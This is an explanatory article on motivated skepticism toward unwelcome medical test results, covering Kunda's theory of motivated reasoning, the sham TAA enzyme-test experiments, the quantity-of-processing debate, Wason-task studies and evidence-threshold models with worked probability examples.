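# Motivated skepticism toward unwelcome medical test results

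## What is motivated skepticism toward a medical test result?

Motivated skepticism is the tendency to demand more or better evidence for a conclusion because one does not want it to be true. It is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes influence what they believe. Medical tests are useful for studying it because the same test gives some people a welcome result, meaning one they hope is true, and others an unwelcome one.

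Suppose two colleagues, Anna and Ben, are the same age and both feel well. They give blood on the same morning in a workplace screening for kidney disease, and the same laboratory analyses their samples. Anna learns that her kidneys are fine and puts the letter in a drawer. Ben learns that his sample points to early kidney disease. He wonders whether the laboratory mixed up the samples, remembers that he went to the gym the evening before the test and slept badly, and books a second test at another clinic. If somebody asked them how accurate the screening test is, Anna would probably rate it higher than Ben would.

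Ben shows all three signs of doubt that researchers measure. They ask people how likely the test result is to be correct (the test's perceived accuracy), record whether people repeat the test without being asked, and count the explanations other than illness that people offer when asked what might have caused the result. These signs are weak evidence of motivated skepticism in a single patient. Someone who fully believes a bad result may still want a second test before surgery, and Ben, unlike Anna, has an abnormal reading to explain. So researchers compare groups of people who took the same test, most famously a sham saliva test for an enzyme deficiency that does not exist.

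### Doubting the result and minimizing the condition

Ben could also make his letter less upsetting by accepting that the laboratory is right but deciding that early kidney disease isn't serious, since many people live with it for decades. Psychologists call this minimizing the condition. It is a judgment about how bad the disease would be, not about whether he has it, so someone who thinks the test is worthless can still dread the disease.

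The two reactions have occurred together in laboratory experiments. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the first two experiments with the invented deficiency and noted that people who got the bad result rated the test as less accurate and the deficiency as less serious than people who got the good result did.

Interviews with patients make it easier to distinguish doubting a test result from playing down the disease. *Motives for non-adherence to colonoscopy advice after a positive colorectal cancer screening* draws on interviews with people whose bowel-cancer screening test had found blood. One woman said that she did not trust an unfavourable result from a test done only once. She had had several good mammograms, and after those she would have found a bad one more believable. She doubted the result, but whether her doubt was motivated depends on whether she would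 have trusted a good result from a single test. Another participant said that anyone who is meant to die of cancer will die of it, whatever the surgeons remove. This remark expresses no doubt about the test, and it hardly plays down cancer. A missed follow-up appointment is therefore poor evidence of either reaction unless somebody asks the patient why.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

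The idea that people's wishes influence their beliefs is old, but it drew heavy criticism in the 1970s. Critics pointed out that in all the experiments meant to demonstrate it, people might have reached the flattering conclusion because it seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Kunda tried to answer these critics in her review by collecting better evidence and explaining how a wish could affect reasoning.

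She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. Ben probably has both, since he needs to know whether to start treatment and also very much wants to be healthy.

Accuracy goals make people think harder. When experimenters told people that they would have to justify their judgments to others, they relied less on first impressions and considered more alternatives. The warning helped only if it came before people saw the material, which suggests that it changed how they took in the information, not just how cautiously they answered. Thinking harder does not always help. In one experiment that Kunda cites, people who expected to justify themselves were swayed more by useless information than others were. *Motivated Thinking*, a later handbook chapter by Molden and Higgins,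 puts accuracy in a broader class of nondirectional motives, which also includes the desire for a clear decision, as in a patient who mainly wants the waiting to end.

On Kunda's account, someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion, and instead tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The person searches memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and may combine them into new beliefs. The search is one-sided, but the person does not notice because the facts that come to mind are often true. For example, Ben really did go to the gym. If he had wanted to believe that he was ill, perhaps to explain months of tiredness, he might have thought first of an uncle with kidney trouble.

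The case still has to convince the person who builds it. Kunda writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". If Ben finds nothing he can use against the result, he has to accept it.

Her early evidence, from 1987, came from reactions to a health article rather than a medical test. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no such difference. In a follow-up that Molden and Higgins describe, people read that caffeine caused only mild health problems, and the women's consumption made no difference either. The doubt appeared only in people for whom the claim, if true, was seriously bad news.

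The men in the study help rule out the possibility that heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article simply because they already believed coffee was harmless. If that were the reason, men who drank a lot of coffee should have doubted it too. Kunda calls this a stronger case for motivation than earlier studies offered, which seems about right. But it assumes that men and women start with the same beliefs about caffeine. Also, a woman who has drunk six cups a day for years without trouble has some personal evidence against the article that no man has. That evidence arguably counts for more against a serious illness than against a mild one.

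In a later study, Kunda and a colleague had some people read that caffeine speeds up a serious disease and others read that it slows the disease, which is bad news for people who avoid coffee. In each case the threatened readers were less persuaded and listed fewer strengths in the methods of the study they read about. They could still tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, but they gave the strong parts less credit than unthreatened readers did. This fits the claim that people doubt only as far as they can justify it. It is weaker evidence against prior belief as the cause, since people who avoid coffee may do so because they already think it unhealthy.

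Thagard and Kunda's *Hot Cognition* (1987) offered a more mechanical version of the theory, based on what can be called an evidence threshold, the strength of evidence at which a person stops looking and accepts a conclusion. Their computer program contains a simple description of a person, such as Sandra, who drinks coffee and wants to be healthy. Given examples of coffee drinkers with fibrocystic disease (a breast condition), the program considers the generalization that coffee drinkers get the disease. Before drawing that conclusion, it checks what the conclusion would mean for Sandra's goals. If the conclusion is irrelevant to them, the program applies an ordinary rule. If it serves her goals, the program lowers the threshold and searches memory for supporting cases, and if it threatens them, the program raises the threshold and searches for counterexamples. The program still accepts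 a threatening conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, and then reassesses how much the threatened goal matters to her.

The program makes the theory precise enough to run, but that is no evidence that people work the same way. Thagard and Kunda admitted that they had no direct support at the time for the idea that people apply stricter rules to threatening evidence. Later experimenters looked for it by observing when people stop examining the evidence. In one experiment with the sham saliva test, people who hoped that a paper strip would change colour watched it much longer than people who hoped that it would not, according to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

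### How far should anyone trust a positive result?

Ben may be right to want a second test, because medical tests can be wrong. CancerQuest's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a false positive leads a physician to suspect a disease that is not there. A false negative leads a physician to miss a disease that the patient has. Human error and the limits of the technique can both produce false positives.

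Two figures describe how often a test avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of people *with* the condition who test positive, so a very sensitive test misses few cases. Specificity is the share of people *without* the condition who test negative, so a very specific test raises few false alarms.

Ben has a positive result and wants to know whether he is ill. The positive predictive value is the probability that a person who tests positive has the condition. It depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, but also on the prior, which is the probability one gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. If kidney disease is rare among people like Ben, the healthy people screened vastly outnumber the sick ones, and even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false positives than true ones. If Ben had come in with swollen ankles and a family history, the same positive result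 would deserve more trust. Merck Manuals' *Medical Testing Decisions* tells patients that tests done "just in case", before a doctor has narrowed down the possibilities, can increase the chances of a false positive.

Professionals also get this wrong, sometimes by trusting a result too much. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, a paper on how people combine the results of medical tests, cites several studies in which most counselors believed that a positive HIV test means certain infection. A patient who doubts a positive result may judge it more accurately than those counselors did.

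This complicates the measurement of perceived accuracy. When a researcher asks Anna and Ben how likely their results are to be correct, the right answers differ even though the test is the same. If the disease is rare, Anna's negative result is almost certainly correct, while Ben's positive result may well be wrong. An impartial person would therefore rate the two results differently, and only the part of the gap between Anna's and Ben's ratings that exceeds this difference could count as motivated skepticism.

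### Wish or expectation?

Ben's result was unwelcome, but it was also unexpected, because he felt fine. Among healthy people who take a screening test, unwelcome results are nearly always unexpected too, which is why the old dispute over whether motive or prior belief explains the skepticism continues. Kunda recognized this problem in the experiments with the invented deficiency. College students tend to assume that they are healthier than average, and a student who assumes this can infer, without any wishful thinking, that a test that finds something wrong is a poor one.

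Outside the laboratory, the result people want sometimes differs from the one they expect. *That same stigma...that same hatred and negativity* reports interviews with people living with HIV about their COVID-19 tests. One man did not believe his negative result, though it was apparently good news, because he expected a positive one: his body was hot and he seemed to have every symptom he had heard about. A positive result can also be welcome. In *Use of the FebriDx point-of-care test for lower respiratory tract infections*, an interview study in primary care, patients whose result suggested a bacterial infection were often pleased because it confirmed that they were ill and meant that a doctor could do something about it. Some patients with negative results were disappointed.

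Doctors provide a cleaner comparison because the illness is not their own. According to *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, a study covering 1,253 patients, physicians interpreted 65.8% of abnormal results as normal when they had ordered the test for reassurance, compared with 27.7% when they had ordered it to confirm a diagnosis. They were also much less likely to dismiss an abnormal result if they had thought beforehand that disease was probable. Some of these judgments may be sound, since tests ordered for reassurance may more often come back only slightly out of range. But the findings suggest that a low expectation of disease can make people doubt a result considerably even when they have no personal reason to fear it.

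Wishes may still have an effect. The same dispute arose in research on how people explain their own successes and failures, where Molden and Higgins conclude that expectation and motivation both play a part. The debate continues in Jettinghoff's doctoral thesis, *Believe What You Will* (2025), which challenges the view that much apparently motivated reasoning is rational updating from strong prior knowledge. His participants doubted good evidence against their preferred beliefs, and they also treated anecdotes and single non-expert opinions as evidence when these were favourable. He also disagrees with Kunda about whether people need to feel objective. Many of his participants openly approved of letting moral or emotional goals guide their factual beliefs, and those who disapproved of social and emotional bias showed no self-serving bias in his studies. However, accepting welcome anecdotes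 is quite different from doubting an unwelcome laboratory report.

The first question for the experiments is whether the wish or the expectation causes the extra doubt. The second is whether the same doubt carries over to answers that AI systems argue for. AI safety researchers have proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. A judge who hopes that one answer is false might demand more proof from the system arguing for it, much as Ben wants a second test where Anna accepted one. This is only an analogy so far, and a judge weighing two arguments is in a different position from a patient reading a test result.

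## What did people do when a fictitious enzyme test gave them bad news?

Students who were told after a sham saliva test that they lacked an enzyme trusted the test less than students who were told they were fine. They also took longer to accept the result, retested themselves more often and thought of more reasons why it might be wrong. The psychologists John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle published an experiment using the test (the TAA test, after "thioamine acetylase") in 1986, and several later experiments used it too.

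The experimenter starts with a cover story, telling a student that some people lack the enzyme, that this is bad for their health, and that a little saliva on a strip of paper can reveal the deficiency. The experimenter also explains what a change of colour would mean. The student takes the test, reads the result and fills in a questionnaire that asks, among other things, how accurate the test is and how serious the deficiency is. In the debriefing, the experimenter admits that the deficiency is made up and that the result had nothing to do with the student's health.

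In 1992, Ditto and David Lopez controlled who got bad news by changing their explanation of the test strip's colours. Gilbert describes the experiment in a summary reprinted by Decision Science News. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. They told some students that it would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did *not* have it. The unchanged strip was therefore good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

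### Why invent a deficiency?

In a real screening, people who get bad results differ from people who get good ones. On average they may be older, have more symptoms or have more relatives with the disease. If they also trust the test less, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the result or one of these other differences caused the distrust.

With an invented deficiency, the experimenter can assign the diagnosis at random. If Anna and Ben had been students in such an experiment, something like a coin toss would have decided which of them got the bad result. With enough students, the two groups will be similar in health, sleep, pessimism and trust in laboratories, so any large difference in how they react probably comes from the result itself. An experimenter could do the same with kidney disease, but would then have to lie to people about an illness that some of them might really have.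 Also, nobody has read about an invented deficiency or has a relative who had it.

Students randomly assigned an unwelcome result usually also find it surprising, so random assignment does not show whether they doubt the result because they dislike it or because they didn't expect it.

### Doubting the diagnosis and finding the symptoms

In their 1986 experiment, Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle used the test to lead some students to believe that they had the deficiency and others to believe that they did not. They also led some students to think that the deficiency was common and others to think that it was rare.

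Students who got the bad result rated the test as less accurate and the deficiency as less serious than other students did, a finding Kunda later cited in her review. Students who thought the deficiency was rare judged it more serious than those who thought it was common. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since most complaints that nearly everyone has are mild. Using it doesn't require wishful thinking, although someone with a new diagnosis might want to use it.

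A positive result deserves more trust when the condition is common, so hearing that the deficiency is common should make a bad result more believable as well as less frightening. That is a good reason to ask people about accuracy and seriousness separately, since asking only how upset they were would not reveal both effects.

The lower ratings of seriousness could also have an innocent explanation. A student who feels well and has just tested positive knows of one person who has the deficiency and feels well, while a student who tested negative has no such example. The first student could reasonably conclude that the deficiency is milder than it sounded, even without wanting to believe it.

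In Croyle and Gerald Sande's *Denial and Confirmatory Search* (1988), students who tested positive again played down the deficiency and doubted the test, but they also remembered more of its supposed symptoms than students who tested negative. The diagnoses were assigned at random, so there is no reason to think that the students who tested positive had actually had more symptoms. More likely, the diagnosis prompted them to search their memories, and people who try to remember something as common as a headache usually can.

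A simple version of motivated reasoning does not easily explain this result. On Kunda's account, people who want to be healthy search their memories for evidence that they are, yet these students recalled evidence that they were ill. They may have taken the diagnosis seriously enough to check it against their experience while still hoping it was wrong, since giving a test a lower accuracy rating is not the same as rejecting it. Or some students may have mostly doubted the test while others mostly found symptoms, because a difference between group averages does not show that the same people did both.

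### The strip that never changed colour

Ditto and Lopez wanted to observe how people reach a judgment about a result, not just record that judgment afterward with a questionnaire. The unchanging strip let them do this. A strip that was still white after half a minute might yet turn green, so the students had to decide for themselves when the test was over.

The students who hoped the strip would turn green watched it "a lot longer", in Gilbert's words, although both groups had the same evidence, a strip that had not yet changed.

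Ditto and Lopez used the saliva test in two of the paper's three studies and measured more than the waiting time. Students with the unfavourable result were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and cited more "life irregularities", the researchers' term for unusual things in their recent lives, such as Ben's gym visit and bad night's sleep, that might have affected the result.

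Retesting alone is weak evidence of doubt, since even someone who believes a bad result may want a second test. The irregularities students reported are better evidence. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of bad nights and skipped meals, so the students with bad news were probably quicker to remember such things or to count them as relevant. Students with good news, like Anna, had less to explain. Students' ratings of the test's accuracy measure doubt most directly, though they depend on what the student expected before the test. It is hard to conclude much from any one of these measures, but a student who waits, retests, finds excuses and then rates the test as inaccurate is behaving much like someone who doubts it.

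### Could the students simply have been careful?

People also take more time when they want to be accurate. Kunda notes that experimenters usually create this goal by making mistakes matter more, without making any particular answer more attractive. A possible diagnosis makes mistakes matter more, but it also makes one answer more attractive, because the student would much rather be healthy. The students might therefore have waited longer mainly because they wanted to get the answer right, rather than because they wanted to be healthy.

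Care alone does not easily explain why the students who got good news watched the strip for less time. They had just as much reason to want the truth about a dangerous deficiency, since wrongly believing they were healthy could have kept them from getting treatment. Bad news may make people think about the stakes in a way that good news does not, but in that case the unwelcome result still prompts the extra care.

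Expectation is harder to rule out as an explanation. A student who assumes she is healthy will expect the strip to turn green if green means healthy, and to stay the same if green means ill. She might wait longer in the first case just because the strip has not yet turned green as she expected.

In the paper's remaining, nonmedical study, Ditto and Lopez asked people to judge another student's intelligence from information on cards that they turned over one at a time. According to Gilbert, the information was quite damning, and people could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

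Counting cards measures how much evidence people want before accepting a conclusion more directly than timing them in front of a test strip. Each card adds a piece of evidence, whereas a person can look at a strip while thinking about something else. The card task also shows that people can demand more evidence when their own health is not at stake, since it was enough that the evidence reflected badly on someone they liked.

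Liking the student may still have affected people's judgments through their expectations, since they could assume that a pleasant student is also clever. They would then start out more confident that he is intelligent and would reasonably need more bad evidence to change their minds. The study therefore doesn't settle the original dispute, which applies to its results too.

The cards and the strip both measure when people stop. Kunda traces the idea of a stopping point to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people decide how good an option needs to be and stop searching when they find one that good. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues applied a similar idea to belief. As she reads their model, people with different wishes reason through essentially the same steps but stop at different points. In Kunda's own account, wishes also influence how people search their memories.

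The number of irregularities students listed cannot by itself show whether bad news sent them looking for excuses or just kept them thinking, because a student who thinks about the result for longer will probably remember more irregularities anyway. The list therefore doesn't clearly favour Kunda, even though it concerns what the students thought of and not just when they stopped.

### Would the results hold outside this experiment?

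Researchers have found a similar pattern with other tests. In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner cites experiments on how people judged results for blood pressure, cholesterol, gum disease and a hypothetical bacterial condition. The doubt therefore probably does not depend on something peculiar to the TAA test. But these experiments did not directly replicate the 1992 studies, and similar judgments of a result do not confirm that people would again wait longer or retest more often.

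Even with the TAA test, bad news did not always provoke doubt. Renner describes a 1998 experiment by Ditto and colleagues in which students accepted a bad result about as readily as a good one when the information about the test suggested that it was reliable. The earlier students may have been so quick to doubt partly because a strip of paper is easy to doubt. Ben would have far fewer excuses for doubting a biopsy that two pathologists had examined.

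Suspicion of the experimenter could have inflated the effect. A student told in a psychology laboratory that she has an unfamiliar enzyme deficiency may suspect, correctly, that the test is fake, while a student told that she is fine has less reason to suspect this. If so, some of the lower accuracy ratings reflect distrust of the experiment rather than a general tendency to doubt unwelcome medical results.

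The participants in these experiments were mostly healthy students in small samples, and they reacted within minutes. A real patient has weeks or months to repeat the test, talk to a doctor and get used to the idea, and may eventually accept a result that first seemed absurd. Doubt could also persist, because a patient who must start a diet or take daily tablets has a continuing reason to hope that the laboratory made a mistake. The TAA test measures the first reaction well, but it is a poor guide to how long the doubt lasts or whether anyone misses treatment because of it.

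### The ethics of a false diagnosis

The experimenters told healthy people that they were ill so that they could assign the bad news at random. Psychologists' professional codes allow deception only when the value of the research justifies it and no honest method would work, and they require researchers to explain it afterwards. A student can agree to a saliva test but not to a false diagnosis, because knowing about it would ruin the experiment.

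The debriefing is easier because the deficiency is invented. A student who learns that nobody has ever had the condition has no reason to keep fearing it. A false blood pressure reading would be harder to take back, because the student could go home still wondering whether it was right. Even after the debriefing, a student who spent part of the session remembering headaches still remembers them, and might reasonably be slower to trust the next researcher who offers a medical test.

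Researchers can avoid this deception by screening for real conditions. In her own study, Renner measured people's cholesterol and told them their actual readings. This meant she could not randomly assign people to good or bad news. Many people also expected the bad news they got. At the first screening, 285 of the 413 people with a reading above the recommended level had expected a high one.

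## Do people dismiss bad news or examine it more closely?

The experiments mostly suggest that people examine bad news more closely than good news, although they tend to look for its faults rather than its strengths. A student who gave the TAA test a low rating after bad news might have simply decided that she was healthy and marked the test down to match, or she might have thought hard about the result and noticed real weaknesses in the test that students with good news never looked for. Her rating would be the same either way, so later experimenters varied the quality of the evidence and checked who noticed the difference.

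### Two explanations for the same doubt

According to the distortion account, people protect their view of themselves by undermining whatever threatens it. Ben wants to be healthy, so he treats the laboratory's letter as unreliable, and would do so however good the laboratory was. Renner calls this the common interpretation of experiments like those with the TAA test.

Ditto and his colleagues proposed an alternative, the quantity-of-processing view, which holds that people examine unwelcome information thoroughly and accept welcome information after little thought. Bad news attracts attention because it may call for action. Ben reads his letter three times, looks up the test and learns that hard exercise can affect a kidney reading. Anna puts hers in a drawer and would probably not notice if it had the wrong date of birth. On this view, neither of them distorts the evidence, and Ben has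 more doubts because he thought about his result more.

The two accounts make different predictions about how ratings change with the quality of the test. If Ben distorts the evidence, he should give his bad result a low rating whether the test is excellent or poor. If he examines it more closely, as the quantity-of-processing view holds, he will find many faults in a poor test and few in an excellent one, so his rating should rise with the quality of the test. Anna's rating should hardly change, because she isn't looking for faults. This view therefore predicts a low rating only when bad news comes from a poor test. Bad news from a good test should be rated about as highly as good news from any test.

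This comparison is a fair test of blanket denial, but Kunda's theory is harder to refute this way. An excellent medical test leaves people fewer excuses to reject its result, so even someone looking only for excuses would respond to the test's quality.

### Changing the reliability of the saliva test

Ditto and four colleagues made the comparison in the third study of *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (1998). As Molden and Higgins describe it, the test in this version supposedly detected TAA in the body, and the experimenters told everyone that they had tested positive. They told half the participants that TAA was good for their health and the other half that it was bad. They also told some participants that the test's false positive rate was 10% and others that it was 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

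Participants who received good news judged the test highly valid at either rate. Those who received bad news largely dismissed it at the 10% rate but trusted it more at the 0.05% rate.

The false positive rate should strongly affect how much people trust a positive result. Suppose 5% of people have TAA in their bodies and the test never misses it. Out of 1,000 people, 50 have TAA and test positive. At the 10% rate, 95 of the other 950 also test positive, so only about a third of the positive results are correct. At the 0.05% rate, the 950 produce less than one false positive on average, and about 99% of the positive results are correct. On these assumed figures, the participants with good news made the worse mistake, because they ignored a difference that should have changed their minds.

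According to Renner's summary, people accepted bad news from the reliable test about as readily as good news. If so, closer scrutiny can explain the whole pattern. Molden and Higgins instead report that people with bad news found the reliable test only somewhat more valid than the unreliable one. If they are right, people went on doubting a test that seldom raises a false alarm, which scrutiny alone doesn't easily explain. These people may have been distorting the evidence, or they may simply have found it hard to believe that they had something harmful in their bodies. In both summaries, people with bad news reacted more to the test's reliability than people with good news did, as the quantity-of-processing view predicts.

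One weakness of the study is that its rating scale may partly explain why participants who received good news seemed indifferent to the test's reliability. If they already rated the unreliable test near the top of the scale, they could not rate the reliable one much higher.

Ditto and colleagues also tested whether doubting takes effort. According to Molden and Higgins, people under cognitive load, meaning that something else occupied part of their attention, were substantially less critical of unfavourable evidence than people who could concentrate. If disbelief were a reflex, distraction should not have weakened it. This suggests Ben might have accepted his letter more easily if he had opened it while looking after two small children. But a one-sided search for excuses also takes effort, so distraction would disrupt it just as much as it would an honest examination.

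### What are threatened readers looking for?

The number of faults people find depends on how hard they look and what they are looking for. In a 1992 study by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken, described by Molden and Higgins, people read scientific reports claiming either a strong or a weak link between caffeine and serious health risks. The women most threatened by the reports were the least convinced, put the most effort into finding flaws in the research, and named the most weaknesses.

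This partly supports the quantity-of-processing view, because the threatened women did not simply ignore the report. But looking for flaws is different from trying to find out whether a report is right. A careful and impartial reader would also notice what the researchers did well, and in Kunda's later caffeine study, threatened readers listed fewer strengths than other readers did. Their extra effort seems to have gone mainly into finding flaws.

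People sometimes also distort the evidence when they remember it. Molden and Higgins describe a 1997 experiment by McDonald and Hirt, who showed people a videotape of a college student and made him seem either likeable or unlikeable. The viewers saw his midterm scores and, later, his final exam scores. Those who liked him remembered some midterm scores as lower than they were, which made the final scores look more like an improvement, while those who disliked him remembered some as higher, which made the final scores look more like a decline. Extra scrutiny should have made their memories more accurate, so distortion explains these errors better than scrutiny does. However, the experiment did not involve illness, and the single word "positive" in a laboratory report would be harder to misremember than a list of scores.

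Other threatened readers may stop thinking too soon. In *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, the people for whom a health message about caffeine was most relevant "froze" on the threatening information. They saw the danger as less severe, were less confident that they could change their habits or that changing would help, and found the message less persuasive. Prompting them to think again about caffeine's consequences made them less defensive.

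That is hard to explain with a simple version of the quantity-of-processing view. If doubt came only from thinking more, another round of thinking should have produced more doubt. The subject of the extra thought probably matters. A reader who spends five minutes thinking about what caffeine does to the body is not using that time to examine the study's sample size. The same reader could also both examine and dismiss the message, looking for a flaw first and putting the message aside once she finds one.

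### Can a threat make people reason better?

If people who get bad news look for flaws in it, they should be good at tasks that require looking for flaws. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), using a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

In the original puzzle, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to find out whether the rule is true.

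The right cards are E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose the 4 instead of the 7, but the 4 cannot break the rule. A vowel behind it would fit, and so would a consonant, because the rule applies only to vowels. Only about 20% of people solve the puzzle in a typical study. Wason thought that people fail because they look for cards that could confirm the rule, when they need cards that could disprove it.

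In their first study, Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. The questions led nearly everyone to give either mostly low or mostly high answers, so students could easily see which type they were. The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis, and asked some students to test the hypothesis that everyone of the low type in that study had died early, and others to test the hypothesis that everyone of the high type had. For about half the students, the hypothesis implied that people like them die young.

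The four cards stood for four men from the study and showed "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". To test whether everyone of the low type died early, a student had to turn over "low" and "late death". Of the students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46% chose the right pair, compared with 10% of the others. Nearly everyone turned over the card naming the type in the hypothesis, so the difference came from the late-death card, which people usually overlook.

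In the second study, 80 participants tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers" or "All Asian Americans are smart" and could choose as many cards as they liked, as in Wason's original puzzle. When the stereotype insulted their own group, 52% chose the right cards, compared with 16% when it insulted another group. Participants know the stereotypes about their own group better than others do, but that familiarity did not seem to help, because only 14% succeeded when the stereotype flattered their own group. That condition had just 14 participants, two of whom succeeded.

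In an earlier experiment, George (1991) had people test rules about buying a certain make of car, and 64% picked the card that could disprove an unpleasant rule, compared with 27% for a pleasant one. But the card that could disprove the unpleasant rule read "satisfied buyer", and people liked choosing that card whichever rule they were testing. Dawson and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by using the same four cards for both hypotheses, so a preference for pleasant cards could not explain the difference they found.

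Prior belief could still explain the second study's result. A woman who drives well already knows of an exception to "All women are bad drivers", and other researchers have found that people solve the puzzle somewhat more often when they suspect that the rule is false. Prior belief is less likely to explain the first study's result, because few students can have had a firm opinion on whether emotional monks die young, and the experimenters assigned the hypotheses at random. Students may still have assumed that they would live long themselves, but that gave them little evidence about monks and rabbis.

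These results count heavily against blanket denial, since a student who refused to believe the hypothesis would have had no motive to reason better about it. They also suggest that "quantity" does not quite describe what changes, because offering people money to solve the puzzle makes them try harder but seldom makes them succeed. The threatened students probably did better because they wanted to disprove the rule, which is what the puzzle requires. Dawson and colleagues doubt that the success would carry over to a later puzzle about letters and numbers, because the students were thinking that the rule couldn't be right and had not worked out a general method for testing rules.

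### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people who like a claim ask themselves "Can I believe this?", and they can nearly always say yes because some evidence supports almost any claim. People who dislike a claim ask "Must I believe this?", and they can usually say no because almost any evidence has a weakness. A patient with a welcome test result therefore needs only one reason to trust it, while a patient with an unwelcome result looks for anything that could be wrong with it.

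People will even openly defend a standard of evidence that suits their wishes. In related studies that Dawson and colleagues mention, participants chose the standard they thought appropriate for settling a factual question. Those who wanted to reject the claim chose a version of "Must I believe it?", and those who wanted to accept it chose a version of "Can I believe it?". Each standard is reasonable in its place, but it is a problem when a person's wishes decide which one applies. American courts use both kinds of standard. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court asks only whether a claim is probably true, so the same evidence can fail in one and succeed in the other.

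Dawson and colleagues report that people who did not want to accept a claim usually accepted it after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid. This finding fits Renner's summary of the reliable TAA test better than Molden and Higgins's summary.

### How careful reasoning can lead to a biased conclusion

People who scrutinize only the evidence they dislike can be right about every flaw they find and still reach a biased conclusion. Suppose Ben reads ten studies of his kidney test. Five suggest that he is well, five suggest that he is ill, and two on each side have serious mistakes. He checks only the five unwelcome studies, correctly throws out the two bad ones and keeps all five welcome ones. He now has five studies suggesting that he is well and three suggesting that he is ill. If he had checked all ten, he would have had three on each side.

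The same thing can happen when Ben judges every piece of evidence correctly but decides too early or too late that he has seen enough. Thagard and Kunda's program raised or lowered its evidence threshold depending on whether a conclusion threatened a goal. A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how different thresholds affect a person's conclusions.

Suppose Ben gets clues one at a time about whether he is ill. Each clue has a 75% chance of being right, and he starts out thinking that illness and health are equally likely. He concludes that he is well as soon as the clues for health outnumber the clues for illness by one, but he accepts that he is ill only when the clues for illness lead by three.

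If he is ill, the first clue wrongly points to health 25% of the time, and he stops there. Another 7.5% of the time, illness leads by one or two clues before later clues put health one ahead. He therefore misses the illness 32.5% of the time. If he is well, he wrongly concludes that he is ill only 2.5% of the time.

In general, let r be the chance that a clue is wrong divided by the chance that it is right, which here is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. If a person needs a net clues for the wrong conclusion and b for the right one, the chance of ending up wrong is

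(r^a − r^(a+b)) / (1 − r^(a+b)).

With a = 1 and b = 3, this gives 26/80, or 32.5%. Swapping the two values gives 2/80, or 2.5%. Someone who needs two net clues either way has an error rate of 8/80, or 10%, in both cases.

| Net clues needed | Misses an unwelcome truth | Misses a welcome truth | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the welcome conclusion, 3 for the unwelcome one | 32.5% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
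| 2 for either conclusion | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average assumes that illness and health are equally likely. The even-handed person has an advantage partly because they collect slightly more evidence, an average of 3.2 clues compared with Ben's 2.6.

Ben's unwelcome conclusions are better supported than his welcome ones. He is right about 96% of the time when he concludes that he is ill, compared with 75% when he concludes that he is well. He concludes that he is well in 65% of cases, although he is well in only half of them, so looking only at how he handles bad news would make him seem more careful than he is.

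### Where does the threshold come from?

The example does not explain where the two thresholds come from. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) offers a model in which they would follow from what a person stands to gain or lose by believing something. He says the model fills a gap because most theories of motivated reasoning are stated only in words, although Thagard and Kunda had a working computer program in 1987.

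Rigoli's model has two unconscious stages. First, the mind combines its prior beliefs with the new evidence to calculate how probable each hypothesis is. It then works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, which is the average of the value of accepting it if it is true and if it is false, weighted by the probability of each case. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain.

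In Rigoli's example, a person unconsciously gives climate change a 20% probability of being real. Accepting it has a value of 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person believes in climate change, despite judging it improbable in the first stage. The head of an oil company might assign very different values.

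Suppose that wrongly believing he is ill would be nine times as bad for Ben, in fear and disruption, as wrongly believing he is well. By this calculation, he will believe the diagnosis only if its probability is above 90%. In this model, a person can have a biased belief without misjudging the evidence, because the bias enters after the first stage has finished.

But in its basic form, the model starts with an observation the person has already made, so it does not explain why students who get bad news keep watching a strip or look harder for flaws. It also fits the reliability study only with extra assumptions. Rigoli measures confidence by how far the chosen belief's expected value exceeds the next best belief's. In general, a less reliable test should shrink that margin for people who get good news too, yet they rated the test highly at both rates.

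In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read explain motivated reasoning with a network of connected beliefs instead of a threshold. Beliefs that fit together strengthen each other, beliefs that conflict weaken each other, and the network settles into a state where most of them agree. They consider this process usually useful, but it goes wrong when one belief or connection has too much weight. If Ben's belief that he is healthy has too much weight, it could lower his opinion of the laboratory and make his gym visit seem more important, and both changes would strengthen that belief. In the threshold example, by contrast, Ben never changes his mind about how strong a clue is.

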